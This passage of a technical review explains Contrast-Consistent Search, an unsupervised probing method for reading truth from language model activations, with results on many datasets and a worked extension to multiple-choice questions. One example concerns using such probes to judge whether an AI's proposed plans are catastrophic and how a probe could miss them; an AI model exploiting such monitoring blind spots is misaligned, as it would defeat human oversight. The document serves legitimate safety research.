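| UnifiedQA encoder | 63.6 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 62.9 | 83.1 | 75.3 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 72.9 | 77.4 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0 | 55.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Mean | 63.9 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 86.7 |

Random probes score highly partly because the usual scoring rule reverses any probe that gets less than half the answers right. The contrast pairs account for the rest. In the earlier two-number example of centring, only the truth number remained, so any probe with some weight on that number sorts the questions perfectly, whatever its other weight. Real activations are messier, but if truth accounts for much of the difference within pairs, a random direction will often pick up some of that difference.

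CCS closes 57 percent of the gap between chance accuracy (50 percent) and the supervised probe's accuracy, but only 31 percent of the gap between the random probes and the supervised probe. Training helped a lot on UnifiedQA's decoder and not at all on GPT-Neo, where the average random probe did slightly better than CCS. CCS's 55 percent accuracy on GPT-Neo could be mistaken for a weak but real success if it were compared only with chance.

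To estimate how often a random probe would match CCS by chance, one should score many random probes under the same sign rule and look at the full distribution of their scores, not just the average.

CCS can also find many accurate directions. To test this, it is trained repeatedly, with each new direction forced to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. On datasets where a supervised probe gets at least 90 percent, average accuracy on UnifiedQA drops only slightly over 20 such probes. Removing the first direction lowers accuracy from 92 percent to 91.

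Schouten and Bloem give a smaller example from Llama 2 7B. On SNLI, the first and third principal components of the pair differences are orthogonal by construction, and each has an accuracy of 77 percent.

This makes it hard to argue that an accurate CCS probe has found the model's only representation of truth. Two orthogonal probes may agree on most test questions but disagree on harder ones, and the loss doesn't determine which one to trust.

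### What the contrast pairs contribute

The table's fourth column shows CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component), which Burns and colleagues introduced alongside CCS. It starts from the same centred pairs, subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Pairs on one side of zero get "Yes" and pairs on the other side get "No", with the same sign ambiguity as in CCS. CRC-TPC has no consistency or confidence term and doesn't need random starts.

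In the original experiment, CRC-TPC averaged 70.1 percent, or 98 percent of CCS's accuracy. It did better than CCS on RoBERTa (65.7 percent against 62.1) and much worse on T0 (65.3 against 77.6). Another variant, which looks for a direction where the differences form two tight clusters, averaged 70.2 percent. In *Comparing Optimization Targets*, the top principal component was more accurate than CCS on average. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from the contrast pairs and the centring, which these methods share. The loss that Burns and colleagues designed adds little on average.

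This doesn't mean that consistency and confidence are irrelevant, because CRC-TPC rewards both indirectly. Write s⁺ = w·h̃⁺ and s⁻ = w·h̃⁻ for the totals that a direction w gives the two texts of a pair. CRC-TPC looks for the direction of fixed length with the largest average of (s⁺ − s⁻)². Schouten and Bloem include a decomposition of this quantity in their paper, which for centred activations amounts to:

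average of (s⁺ − s⁻)² = average of (s⁺)² + average of (s⁻)² − 2 × average of s⁺s⁻

The two squares are large when the totals are far from zero, which corresponds to the confidence term. The last part raises the sum when the totals have opposite signs, which corresponds to the consistency term. For example, a pair with totals 2 and −2 contributes 16, while a pair with totals 2 and 2 contributes 0.

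A pair with totals 2 and 0 still contributes 4, although it is far from consistent. So CRC-TPC can choose a direction along which activations vary a lot, even if the two sides vary independently. This probably explains some failures in Schouten and Bloem's experiments. When they took activations from the full stop after the answer, CRC-TPC got 51 percent on statements about the locations of cities, while CCS got 99 percent. The second principal component got 97 percent, so truth was clearly present in the differences, but something else varied more.

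*Comparing Optimization Targets* tests the balance between the two demands. Its loss rewards a large distance between the two texts along the probe's direction and penalises pairs whose midpoint is far from zero. One setting of the balance produced directions fairly close to those of CCS, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63. (Identical directions score 1, and random ones scored about 0.02 against CCS.) Another setting, chosen with labels, reached 75.6 percent accuracy, more than CCS or CRC-TPC. The paper concludes that CCS succeeds because of the paired data and that the exact loss isn't essential.

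Anyone using CCS should therefore also run CRC-TPC on the same activations, which takes little extra work. If CRC-TPC is equally accurate, the accuracy of CCS is not evidence that its loss was needed.

### Thirty random starts

Burns and colleagues kept only their lowest-loss probe, but Schouten and Bloem reported results across 30 random starts, using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B and nine datasets. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of CCS's accuracy, with CRC-TPC for comparison, for activations from the answer word and from the full stop after it.

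| Dataset | CCS, answer (%) | CRC-TPC, answer (%) | CCS, full stop (%) | CRC-TPC, full stop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 | 91 ± 0 | 56 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 98 | 100 ± 1 | 99 |
| City locations | 99 ± 0 | 99 | 99 ± 0 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 | 93 ± 0 | 53 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 | 87 ± 7 | 87 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 | 82 ± 16 | 86 |
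| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 77 | 85 ± 6 | 81 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 54 | 48 ± 2 | 49 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 49 | 54 ± 7 | 58 |

The random start made almost no difference on simple facts and product reviews, but it could change accuracy by more than 40 points on the datasets in the middle of the table. On SNLI with the answer word, the worst start got 49 percent, the median 86 and the best 90. On EntailmentBank with the full stop, the figures were 48, 93 and 94. Someone who trained only one probe on either dataset could have concluded that CCS worked very well or not at all.

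On COPA and RTE, most starts scored close to chance, though the best reached 68 percent on each. Some scores fell below 50 percent, so Schouten and Bloem can't have reported whichever labelling did better on the test questions, which makes their test stricter than the original one.

The differences between datasets fit with the confidence term's pull toward directions of high variance. That pull helps when truth is the largest difference within the pairs, as it seems to be for city locations, but leads the probe away from truth when another difference is larger. Schouten and Bloem found that on COPA the largest difference was whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant.

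Keeping the run with the lowest loss may avoid some bad starts, and it remains standard practice. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false output, includes CCS as a baseline and selects among restarts by loss. It sets the sign using labels from the training questions, which is fairer than using the test labels. But selection by loss works only if accurate probes have lower losses than inaccurate ones.

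### Low loss without truth: negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found CCS probes with very low loss but accuracy close to chance. They trained the probes on LLaMA 30B, using pairs made of a simple statement about scientific facts or companies and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Linear probes reached losses between 0.002 and 0.004, compared with 0.2 for the best constant output. Their accuracy was 53 to 56 percent, under a scoring rule that can't go below 50.

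A linear probe with thousands of weights, trained on only hundreds of pairs, can split almost any set of pairs into two groups confidently and consistently, so a low loss on the training pairs is weak evidence that it has found a real feature. A low loss on new pairs is better evidence, but the feature may still be something other than truth that also generalizes to new pairs.

Levinstein and Herrmann also trained small neural networks with the same loss. In two of the three layers tested, the networks learned to detect which statement contained the negation, despite the centring. Centring prevents this only for linear probes, because the two sides can still differ in other respects, such as their spread or which features vary together. A nonlinear probe can use these differences, so it needs an extra check.

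Supervised probes did poorly on negated statements too. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks on six labelled sets of statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. Using the language model's last layer, the best of ten probes got 82.6 percent on new statements about scientific facts but 40.8 percent on negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6 percent, or 60.1 percent in the best of three layers.

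Those probes were trained with labels, so their failure isn't evidence about the CCS loss in particular. But it does mean that a supervised ceiling of 83 percent on plain statements doesn't guarantee that the same direction works on negated ones, so a user who cares about both kinds of statement has to measure accuracy on each.

The CCS results are hard to reconcile with Schouten and Bloem's 99 percent on city locations. Levinstein and Herrmann used a different model and took activations from its last nine layers, while Schouten and Bloem used a middle layer. The contrast pairs may also matter. Schouten and Bloem describe pairs that end in different answers, such as "Between green and blue, grass is green" and the same text ending in "blue". Adding "not" changes the grammar of the statement, and earlier results showed that truth directions can reverse under negation. No experiment here separates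 these explanations, but pairs that differ only in the answer look safer.

### When the probe recovers correct answers

CCS needs a high supervised ceiling, but it can score poorly even with one. In *Comparing Optimization Targets*, the supervised probe averaged 88.4 percent on UnifiedQA's encoder, while CCS averaged 68.6. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, CCS got 52.3 percent with the encoder and 97.8 with the decoder. (UnifiedQA's training data included BoolQ, which may explain the very high score.) The encoder probe's outputs were also more confident, so choosing between the two probes by confidence would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

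CCS works best when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, which would explain why it sometimes needs very little data. Burns and colleagues sometimes got good accuracy after training it on a single contrast pair, although results varied greatly between datasets. One pair can be enough if most directions that separate the pairs also separate true from false. Otherwise, more pairs of the same kind won't necessarily help, because they contain the same competing feature.

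The problem persists in newer and larger models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tested CCS as a baseline for its label-free method on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. CCS was 67 percent accurate at judging solutions to school maths problems, 63 percent on common misconceptions and 53 percent on which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. These figures are for the best layer and sign, and accuracy varied a lot between layers.

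The paper's own method got 77, 91 and 68 percent. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, while checking for logical contradictions, and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. Fine-tuning on correct labels gave 78 percent on the maths and 92 on the misconceptions, so the models could do far better than their CCS accuracy suggested. But the paper doesn't give the accuracy of a supervised linear probe on the same activations, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the CCS loss and how much from the limits of linear probes.

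CCS also needs the two answers to be right about equally often in the training questions, because centring otherwise removes part of the truth signal. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* tested this by discarding some of the questions with one of the answers. Accuracy fell considerably once the split reached 20 to 80 on IMDB film reviews and about 10 to 90 on RTE. CCS therefore tolerates moderate imbalance, at least on these two datasets, and a user who roughly knows the split can judge whether it is likely to be a problem.

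The write-up gives the example of asking whether each plan an AI system proposes would be catastrophic for humanity. The right answer should nearly always be "no", so centring would remove most of the signal. Listing "yes" and "no" in random order as choice 1 and choice 2 would restore the balance. But a probe could then get a low loss by always picking whichever choice is "no". It would have excellent accuracy on this dataset but miss every catastrophic plan.

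## Preparing questions with three or more options

*Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, a Stanford course project by Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer, extends CCS to questions with four options. One of its examples is "What is the capital of France?", with the options (A) Paris, (B) London, (C) Rome and (D) Madrid. There are three ways to turn such a question into texts for a probe: keep two of the options and discard the rest, write a separate contrast pair for each option, or write one text per option and treat the texts as a group.

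| Construction | Texts for four options | Texts for k options | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options kept | 2 | 2 | Exactly one of the two kept options is right |
| One pair per option | 8 | 2k | Each option is either right or wrong |
| Contrast group | 4 | k | Exactly one option is right |

### Keeping two options

Burns and colleagues reduced each question in their topic datasets to two options, the right topic and one wrong one. Our example might become "Choice 1: Rome. Choice 2: Paris." This method takes only two model runs per question, however many options there were originally, and the two-answer probe works without any changes.

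The catch is that someone has to know that Paris is right in order to keep it. If we kept two options at random, Paris would survive only half the time, because it appears in three of the six possible pairs. With the 14 topics of the encyclopedia dataset, the right one would survive one time in seven. Otherwise both texts would be false, and the CCS loss would still push the probe to call one of them true. So this construction is a good way to build a two-answer test from labelled data, but it can't answer a new four-option question. (Shortening a list has the same catch when four options remain. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) cuts longer lists down to the correct answer and three random wrong ones, which also requires the answer key.)

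The shortened question is also easier. A probe that chooses Paris over Rome might not choose it over London and Madrid. If a probe prefers the right answer to a randomly drawn wrong one 80 percent of the time, and its three comparisons are independent, it will get all three right on 0.8³, or 51 percent, of questions. In practice the comparisons aren't independent, and the figure could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent, depending on how the errors overlap. Two-option accuracy is therefore a fairly poor predictor of accuracy on the full question.

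### A contrast pair for each option

Zancaneli and colleagues also tried ordinary two-answer CCS on each option separately. Each option has two texts, both containing the question and all four options. For option A, Paris, one text ends with the statement that the correct answer is "A", and the other with the statement that it is not "A". The method averages the probe's two estimates for each option, as in the two-answer case, and picks the option with the highest average. According to *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), averaging reduces the bias that comes from phrasing the two statements differently.

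This needs eight texts, twice as many as a contrast group, but it assumes little because A is either the correct answer or not, regardless of B, C and D.

Turning each option into its own yes/no pair loses the connection between the options. Suppose a probe gives "is A" a probability of 0.9 and "is not A" 0.1, and does the same for B, C and D. Each pair is perfectly consistent and fairly confident, but at most one of the four options can be right. Centring stops a linear probe from doing this on every question. But the probe could still rate every option as correct on geography questions and incorrect on history questions, which would give a low loss but no information about which option to pick.

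The sign ambiguity also remains, and a probe with the wrong sign picks the option it should rank last. Counting the "is" statements that the probe classifies as true can resolve the ambiguity without labels. With four options, about one in four should be classified as true if the sign is right, and about three in four if it is wrong.

The word "not" may also cause problems, since Levinstein and Herrmann got poor results with negated statements. Schouten and Bloem's results give some grounds for optimism. They took statements that placed a city in the right or wrong country, with and without a negation, and looked for directions in Llama 2 7B that separated the four versions. They found three perpendicular directions. One separated true statements from false ones, one depended on whether the statement would be true without its negation, and one marked whether the statement was negated.

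CCS should find only the first of these here. Whether Paris is the right answer doesn't change between "is A" and "is not A", so a probe that tracked it would give both texts the same probability and violate consistency. Centring removes the average effect of "not", which leaves the truth of the whole statement, at least if the model represents these texts as neatly as it does simple facts about cities.

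One can also avoid the negation by asking whether a claim is true and appending "Yes" or "No", as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) do in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. For our example, both texts would ask "Is the correct answer A?" and differ only in the last word.

### A contrast group

A contrast group consists of one text per option. Each text contains the question and the full list of options, and ends with the letter of one option as the answer. If a four-option question asks for the capital of France and Paris is option A, the text ending in "A" is true and the other three are false. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, and the option with the highest probability is its answer.

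Zancaneli and colleagues first added the letter directly after the list of options, much as a two-answer prompt ends with "Yes" or "No". In our example, the text would end in "D: Madrid A", where the final letter looks like a typing error. They therefore inserted "The correct answer for the question is option" before the letter to present it as an answer. They report that various changes to the set-up together raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but they don't give a figure for the new wording alone. The new wording is still sensible, because CCS works only if the model evaluates the claim, and the letter alone doesn't state one.

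A group needs half as many texts as separate pairs, but it may save less than half the computing time because all the texts for a question are identical except for their endings. A model that processes text from left to right can process the shared part once and reuse the result. This helps with reading-comprehension questions, where the shared part includes a whole article. Models such as DeBERTa process text in both directions, so a different last word can change the activations at every earlier token, and each text needs a full run.

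Grouping the options, unlike using separate pairs, takes into account that only one can be correct. But it gives only one estimate for each option instead of two. If something about the text for "B" inflates its probability, there is no "is not B" text to reveal the problem.

A design that uses less compute would take the activations from the list of options itself, in a single run. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained supervised probes on the activation at the line break after each option, to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probes did well from the middle layers onward on school science questions. They also transferred to questions that state an object's colour and then ask for it, reaching 100 percent accuracy in the middle and late layers of both models tested.

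But these four activations are harder to compare than the four in a contrast group. At the end of option A, the model has processed only Paris, while at the end of option D it has processed all four cities. Wong and colleagues also found signs that the activation at one option's letter reflects whether the previous option was correct. In a contrast group, every final token comes after the same complete list.

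### Letters or full answers

The text can give the answer by its letter, as in "The correct answer is option A", or in words, as in "The capital of France is Paris".

With letters, every question ends in one of the same four tokens, so it's easy to measure the average effect of each and subtract it. But the model has to connect "A" with Paris before it can judge the claim. Wong and colleagues studied this step in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by training probes to identify the correct option from activations after the list, then reassigning the letters while leaving the answer texts in place. In the middle layers, right after the last option, the probes could still identify the position of the correct text, but not its new letter. In the late layers, just before the model gave its answer, they could identify the letter but no longer the position.

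These models seem to select an answer first and attach the letter to it later. With letter completions, a probe on a middle layer may therefore be too early to detect whether "A" is right, even if the model has already selected Paris. The evidence is indirect because the texts in this experiment stop before the answer letter, while a contrast group supplies one. But it is a good reason to test several layers rather than assume that the best layer for simple true and false statements is also best for letters.

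If the prompt gives the full text of an answer instead of its letter, the model doesn't have to look up the letter, so the list of options can be left out. *Inside-Out* (2025) trains supervised probes on a question followed by a candidate answer, as if the model had just produced that answer. In early experiments, the probes performed about the same when the prompt instead asked the model to verify the answer.

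Full answers differ in truth, but also in length and in how common they are, and the last token may be a whole word or only the end of one. Centring can't remove the effect of "Paris" if only a handful of texts end in "Paris". If the text doesn't list the options, the model has no information about their order, so averaging by position removes nothing specific to the answer. Ending every text with a full stop gives them all the same last token, though its activation can still carry information about the words before it.

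Fixed categories are an exception. If every news story has the same four possible topics, one can compute an average for each topic name. This works well only if the topics are about equally common. Shuffling the list helps correct an imbalance between letters but not between topics, because "sports" is still "sports" wherever it appears.

Using letters for the options doesn't keep their content out of the activations, however. Schouten and Bloem found that pleasantness stood out more than truth in the COPA texts, even though these ended in "choice 1" or "choice 2". In one example, a host serves dinner, and the choices are that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. By the time the model reaches "choice 1", its activation already reflects which event that label refers to.

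### Centring by answer position

Centring contrast groups means computing a separate average for the texts ending in each letter ("A", "B" and so on) and subtracting it from those texts. Zancaneli and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation for each position.

Without this preparation, a probe can satisfy the constraints almost perfectly by always answering "A". Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when the text ends in "A" and 0 otherwise. A probe with a weight of 10 on this number and a constant of −5 gives every "A" text a probability of 0.993 and every other text 0.007. The four probabilities for each question add up to 1.01, and each is close to 0 or 1, but the probe would get only a quarter of the questions right.

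Subtracting the average for each position sets this number to 1 − 1 = 0 in the "A" texts and 0 − 0 = 0 in the others, so the probe can't use it to tell them apart. As with two answers, subtracting a single average over all the texts would leave the "A" texts as easy to distinguish as before.

Now take a number that is 1 when the text is true and 0 when it is false, and suppose that each position is correct for a quarter of the questions. A quarter of the "A" texts are then true, so their average is 0.25, and the same holds for B, C and D. After centring:

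true text: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

false text: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The gap between true and false is still 1, so none of the truth signal is lost. For the question about the capital of France, the four texts now have the values 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero. With k options, the true text has the value 1 − 1/k and each false text has the value −1/k.

With two options, these values are +0.5 and −0.5, and zero is halfway between true and false. With four options, the halfway point is 0.25, so the probe needs a constant to move its dividing line there from zero. With a weight of 10 and no constant, the true text gets a probability of 0.999 and each false one 0.076, for a total of 1.23. With a constant of −2.5, the probabilities become 0.993 and 0.007, and the total falls to 1.01. The constant affects whether the probabilities can meet the constraints, but not which option gets the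 highest probability.

If each of four options has its own pair of texts, centring needs eight averages, one for each combination of a letter with "is" or "is not". A quarter of the "is A" texts are true, and three quarters of the "is not A" texts. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, centring puts the two texts for a right option at +0.75 and −0.75, and those for a wrong option at −0.25 and +0.25. Each pair is still symmetric around zero, as CCS requires, but the gap between the two texts is only a third as large for wrong options, which make up three quarters of the pairs.

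Centring removes only what is tied to position. Each question may have exactly one shortest option, which is Rome in our example. If the shortest option appears equally often in each position, a number that is 1 for that option and 0 for the others becomes 0.75 and −0.25 after centring, the same values as for truth.

LEACE is another way to remove the effect of position. In a follow-up to CCS, researchers from EleutherAI and elsewhere used it to erase all linear information about which member of a contrast pair an activation came from. One could extend this to the four members of a group.

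### When correct answers cluster in one position

The calculation changes if the correct answer appears in some positions more often than others. Suppose A is correct for 70 percent of questions and B, C and D for 10 percent each. The truth number then averages 0.7 for A and 0.1 for each of the others.

When the answer is A, centring leaves the true text at 0.3 and the false ones at −0.1, a gap of 0.4. When the answer is B, the true text is at 0.9, the "A" text at −0.7, and the other two at −0.1, so the gap is at least 1. The true text still scores highest in both cases, but a little noise is much more likely to cause a mistake when the answer is A. Centring therefore biases the probe against the position that is most often right. If A were always right, centring would remove the whole signal. LEACE would have the same problem, because position would then carry information about truth.

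Experimental results don't always match this reasoning. Canavan and colleagues trained two-answer probes only on incorrect solutions to maths problems. Centring should have removed the truth signal, but CCS did at least as well as it did with a balanced set. With only correct solutions, it did much worse, as expected.

It's better to shuffle the options, as in the two-answer case, than to rely on such luck. Options that refer to the list, such as "none of the above", still have to stay at the end.

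### When more or fewer than one option is right

A contrast group depends on exactly one option being right. Test writers usually follow this convention, but some questions ask for the *best* answer, so a wrong option may be partly true.

Suppose we replace Madrid with "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". Options A and D are now both right, so accurate probabilities would be 1, 0, 0 and 1. They add up to 2, so a loss that requires a total of 1 penalises them. Even if the probe gives both options a high probability, picking the most probable option returns only one of them.

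*SATA-BENCH* (2025) consists of questions with several correct options, and one version of its prompt includes the number of options to select. A contrast group would also need this number, to replace the 1 in its constraint. Separate pairs can handle such questions without modification, because "is A" and "is D" can both have a high probability. One would then accept every option above some cut-off, which requires better-calibrated probabilities than picking the highest does.

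If we replace Paris with Lyon, no option is right. Accurate probabilities would all be 0, but the constraint pushes the probe to raise at least one, and picking the highest always produces an answer. Separate pairs at least allow the probe to reject all four options.

Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, to test whether probes would give the judgements less extreme scores. No unsupervised method did this well. The maths solutions accounted for less than 60 percent of the variation in scores, where 50 percent would mean equal confidence on both kinds of text. So a low top score doesn't reliably show that an option is missing, and a high one doesn't show that the list contains the right answer.

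Options can also overlap. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) deals with options that each combine two answers, so "a marker" may appear in two of them. It splits the options into their parts and writes an "is" and an "is not" statement for each distinct part, such as "Chalk is [is not] something you would use to write on a whiteboard." It judges each part once and applies that verdict to every option containing the part. For a probe, this would mean building contrast pairs from the parts and then working out which options are right.

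## Training one probe on the whole set of options

A question with four options gives four centred activations, one for each completed text. Training a single probe on them requires a loss over all four probabilities. Zancaneli and colleagues built such a loss by adapting both terms of the two-answer loss.

### The group loss

The probe itself stays the same. It applies one list of weights w and one constant b to every text in the group, whatever letter the text ends in:

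p_k = σ(w·h̃_k + b)

Here h̃_k is the centred activation of the text for option k, and p_k is the probability that this text is true. Exactly one of the texts is true, so the probabilities for a question with j options should add up to 1. The consistency term is the squared distance from that total:

consistency = [1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_j)]²

With two options this is the original consistency term. The confidence term is new:

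confidence = [−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_j log p_j)]²

The logarithms are natural, and p log p counts as 0 when p is 0. The loss for a question is the sum of the two terms, and training minimises the average loss over all questions. The probe's answer is the option with the highest probability.

−p log p is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the confidence term is small only if every option has a probability close to 0 or 1. If the probabilities add up to 1, the sum inside the brackets is their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Sigmoid outputs don't have to add up to 1, so here the sum is only similar to entropy.

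In the question about the capital of France, if the probe's totals before the sigmoid are +4 for Paris and −4 for London, Rome and Madrid, the probabilities are 0.982 for Paris and 0.018 for each of the others. They add up to 1.036, so the consistency term is 0.036², or about 0.001. Paris contributes 0.018 to the confidence total and each of the other cities contributes 0.072, which makes about 0.235. Squaring this gives 0.055, and adding the consistency term gives a loss of about 0.056.

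Nearly all of this loss comes from the three wrong cities. Paris's probability is 0.018 below 1 and each wrong city's is 0.018 above 0, but each wrong city adds four times as much to the loss as Paris does, because −p log p shrinks more slowly as p approaches 0 than as p approaches 1. The loss also grows with the number of wrong options. With ten options and the same totals of +4 and −4, it would be 0.47. Losses are therefore not comparable between questions with different numbers of options, and questions with more options would dominate the average in a mixed dataset.

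### Useless solutions

Zancaneli and colleagues explain what each term is for but don't work out which uninformative outputs the formula favours. The figures here come from putting values into their formula, not from their experiments.

| Probabilities for four options | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982, 0.018, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
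| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

As with two answers, each term rules out a useless solution that the other allows. Four probabilities of 0.25 satisfy the consistency term, and four probabilities of 0 satisfy the confidence term.

Surprisingly, the group loss is higher when the probe is undecided between all four options (1.92) than when it rejects them all (1). The original two-answer loss is lower for being undecided (0.25) than for rejecting both answers (1). Under the group loss, being undecided between j options gives a loss of (log j)², which is 0.48 for two options, 1.21 for three and 1.92 for four. Rejecting every option gives a loss of 1 however many there are, so being undecided between all the options has the higher loss when there are three or more.

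This property is odd because the loss assumes that one option is right. If the activations don't distinguish a question's four options, the sensible output is 0.25 for each. The group loss instead pushes the probabilities lower, as if none of the options were right.

A probe that ignores its input does best by giving every text a probability of about 0.02. Its loss is then 0.944, lower than at either extreme, so a training loss of 0.9 would mean that the probe had learned almost nothing. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* gives the corresponding loss for two answers as 0.2.

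A probe that has drifted into rejecting every option can still lower its loss by assigning a higher probability to one of them, so training need not get stuck there. Starting from four probabilities of 0.02, raising one to 0.1 and lowering the rest to 0.01 reduces the loss from 0.94 to 0.89. Raising that option to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.33. And since the answer is whichever option has the highest probability, a probe can give all four low probabilities and still rank them correctly. The low probabilities are most harmful if someone reads them as evidence that no option is right.

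### Weighting the two terms

One remedy is to multiply the confidence term by a weight smaller than 1. A probe that is undecided between four options then has a loss of 1.92 times the weight, which is lower than the loss for rejecting all four when the weight is below 1/1.92, or about 0.52. The threshold is 0.83 for three options, 0.39 for five and 0.19 for ten.

Zancaneli and colleagues kept the consistency weight at 1 and tried confidence weights of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which happen to lie on both sides of the threshold. They also tried a consistency weight of 0.8 with a confidence weight of 1, which shifts the balance toward confidence. Accuracy varied with the weights, but the table gives only what the formula implies for probes that ignore their input.

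| Confidence weight | Loss, all at 0 | Loss, all at 0.25 | Best constant probability | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.92 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

As the weight on the confidence term falls, the best constant probability rises smoothly from 0.02 towards 0.25, with no abrupt change at a weight of 0.52. At a weight of 0, the best constant probability is 0.25 and the loss is zero, which is the problem the confidence term was meant to prevent.

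The formula alone doesn't determine the best weight, because the confidence term affects more than the useless solutions. Schouten and Bloem found that in the two-answer case it pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. A lower weight would weaken that pull, which would help if the most prominent difference between the options is unrelated to truth, but hurt if it is truth.

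When the number of options varies across a dataset, it makes sense to divide the confidence term by (log j)² for each question. An undecided probe then has a loss of exactly 1 however many options there are, the same as a probe that rejects every option. A single weight below 1 on the confidence term then gives the undecided probe the lower loss on every question.

### Why the constant matters

The probe doesn't need a constant term with two options, but with four it needs one to place its dividing line halfway between true and false.

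Centring makes the weighted totals w·h̃ average zero over the training texts. In the Paris example, the weights can therefore at best put the true text at +6 and the false ones at −2, and a constant of −2 then moves them to +4 and −4. If the ideal totals are +t and −t, the constant has to be

b = −t(j − 2)/j

This is 0 for two options, −2 for four options with t = 4, and −3.2 for ten.

With the same weights and no constant, the loss would rise from 0.056 to 0.71. Doubling the weights would change the totals to +12 and −4 and reduce the loss to 0.05, but weight decay discourages long weight vectors. The dividing line between true and false would also still be in the wrong place, only a quarter of the way from the false texts to the true one, so ordinary variation among the false texts would push more of them over it.

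Burns and colleagues implement the constant by appending a 1 to every activation, so that b becomes one more weight. For groups, this works only if the 1 is appended after centring, because centring would turn a column of ones into zeros. Weight decay on all the weights would also pull b towards 0, which is the right value with two options but not with four.

All the answer positions must share one constant, even though each has its own average. Separate constants would bring back the differences between positions that centring by position removes. With all the weights at zero, for example, a constant of +4 for A and −4 for the other letters would give probabilities of 0.982, 0.018, 0.018 and 0.018 for every question. The loss would be 0.056, and the probe would always answer "A".

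### The sign with three or more options

With three or more options, the loss distinguishes a probe from its reverse. Flipping the signs of the weights and the constant turns each probability p into 1 − p. If the original probabilities for j options add up to 1, the reversed ones add up to j − 1. For two options this is still 1, which is why two-answer CCS can't distinguish true from false. For four options it is 3, so the consistency term is (3 − 1)² = 4.

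In the example, the reversed probe gives Paris 0.018 and the other three cities 0.982 each, which raises the loss from 0.056 to 3.87. Adjusting the constant doesn't fix this. If the three wrong cities all have the same total, the lowest loss a reversed direction can reach is about 0.92, by giving all four cities very low probabilities.

"Exactly one text is true" and "exactly one text is false" mean the same thing for a pair of texts but different things for a group of four. A group probe therefore needs neither labelled examples nor the kind of conjunctions that Burns and colleagues suggest to fix its sign. It also shouldn't be scored by the usual rule, which takes the better of two labellings. Its accuracy can fall below chance, and such scores should be reported unchanged.

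This works only if the probe scores the wrong options similarly. Suppose the options for the capital of France were Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Tokyo, and the probe's direction tracked how plausible each answer is. The three French cities would score high and Tokyo low. Reversing the direction would put only Tokyo high, so the reversed probe would have the lower loss and would select the most obviously wrong answer. This could happen on real questions, since test writers often include one weak option, but checking the probe on a handful of labelled questions would reveal it.

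### What "exactly one" leaves open

A question with four options has 16 possible patterns of true and false, and only four of them contain exactly one true text. The constraint excludes three quarters of the patterns, while the two-answer constraint excludes half, but it leaves four patterns per question instead of two. For 100 questions, 4¹⁰⁰ sets of answers satisfy the constraint, and only one of them is the answer key.

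Having more options filters out some irrelevant properties. Schouten and Bloem's probes on COPA, the dataset about causes and effects, detected whether an answer was pleasant. Suppose each option is pleasant half the time, independently of the others. Exactly one option is then pleasant on half the questions with two options, but on only a quarter of those with four. A probe for pleasantness violates the constraint on all the other questions. Probes for other properties that each option has or lacks by itself will usually fail in the same way.

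A probe can satisfy "exactly one" on every question by tracking a property that compares the options with each other, such as being the option most people would choose, containing the largest number, or containing the rarest word. Ignoring ties, each of these properties picks out one option per question. The option most people would choose is especially problematic because it matches the right answer on easy questions but differs from it on the questions where help would be most useful. Farquhar and colleagues proved for two answers that arbitrary features can reach the lowest possible loss, and the same reasoning applies to any property that picks one option per question.

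### A softmax instead of separate sigmoids

Zancaneli and colleagues kept the sigmoid from the original method. The usual choice for picking one of several classes is a softmax, which turns the totals z₁ to z_j into probabilities that always add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_j)]

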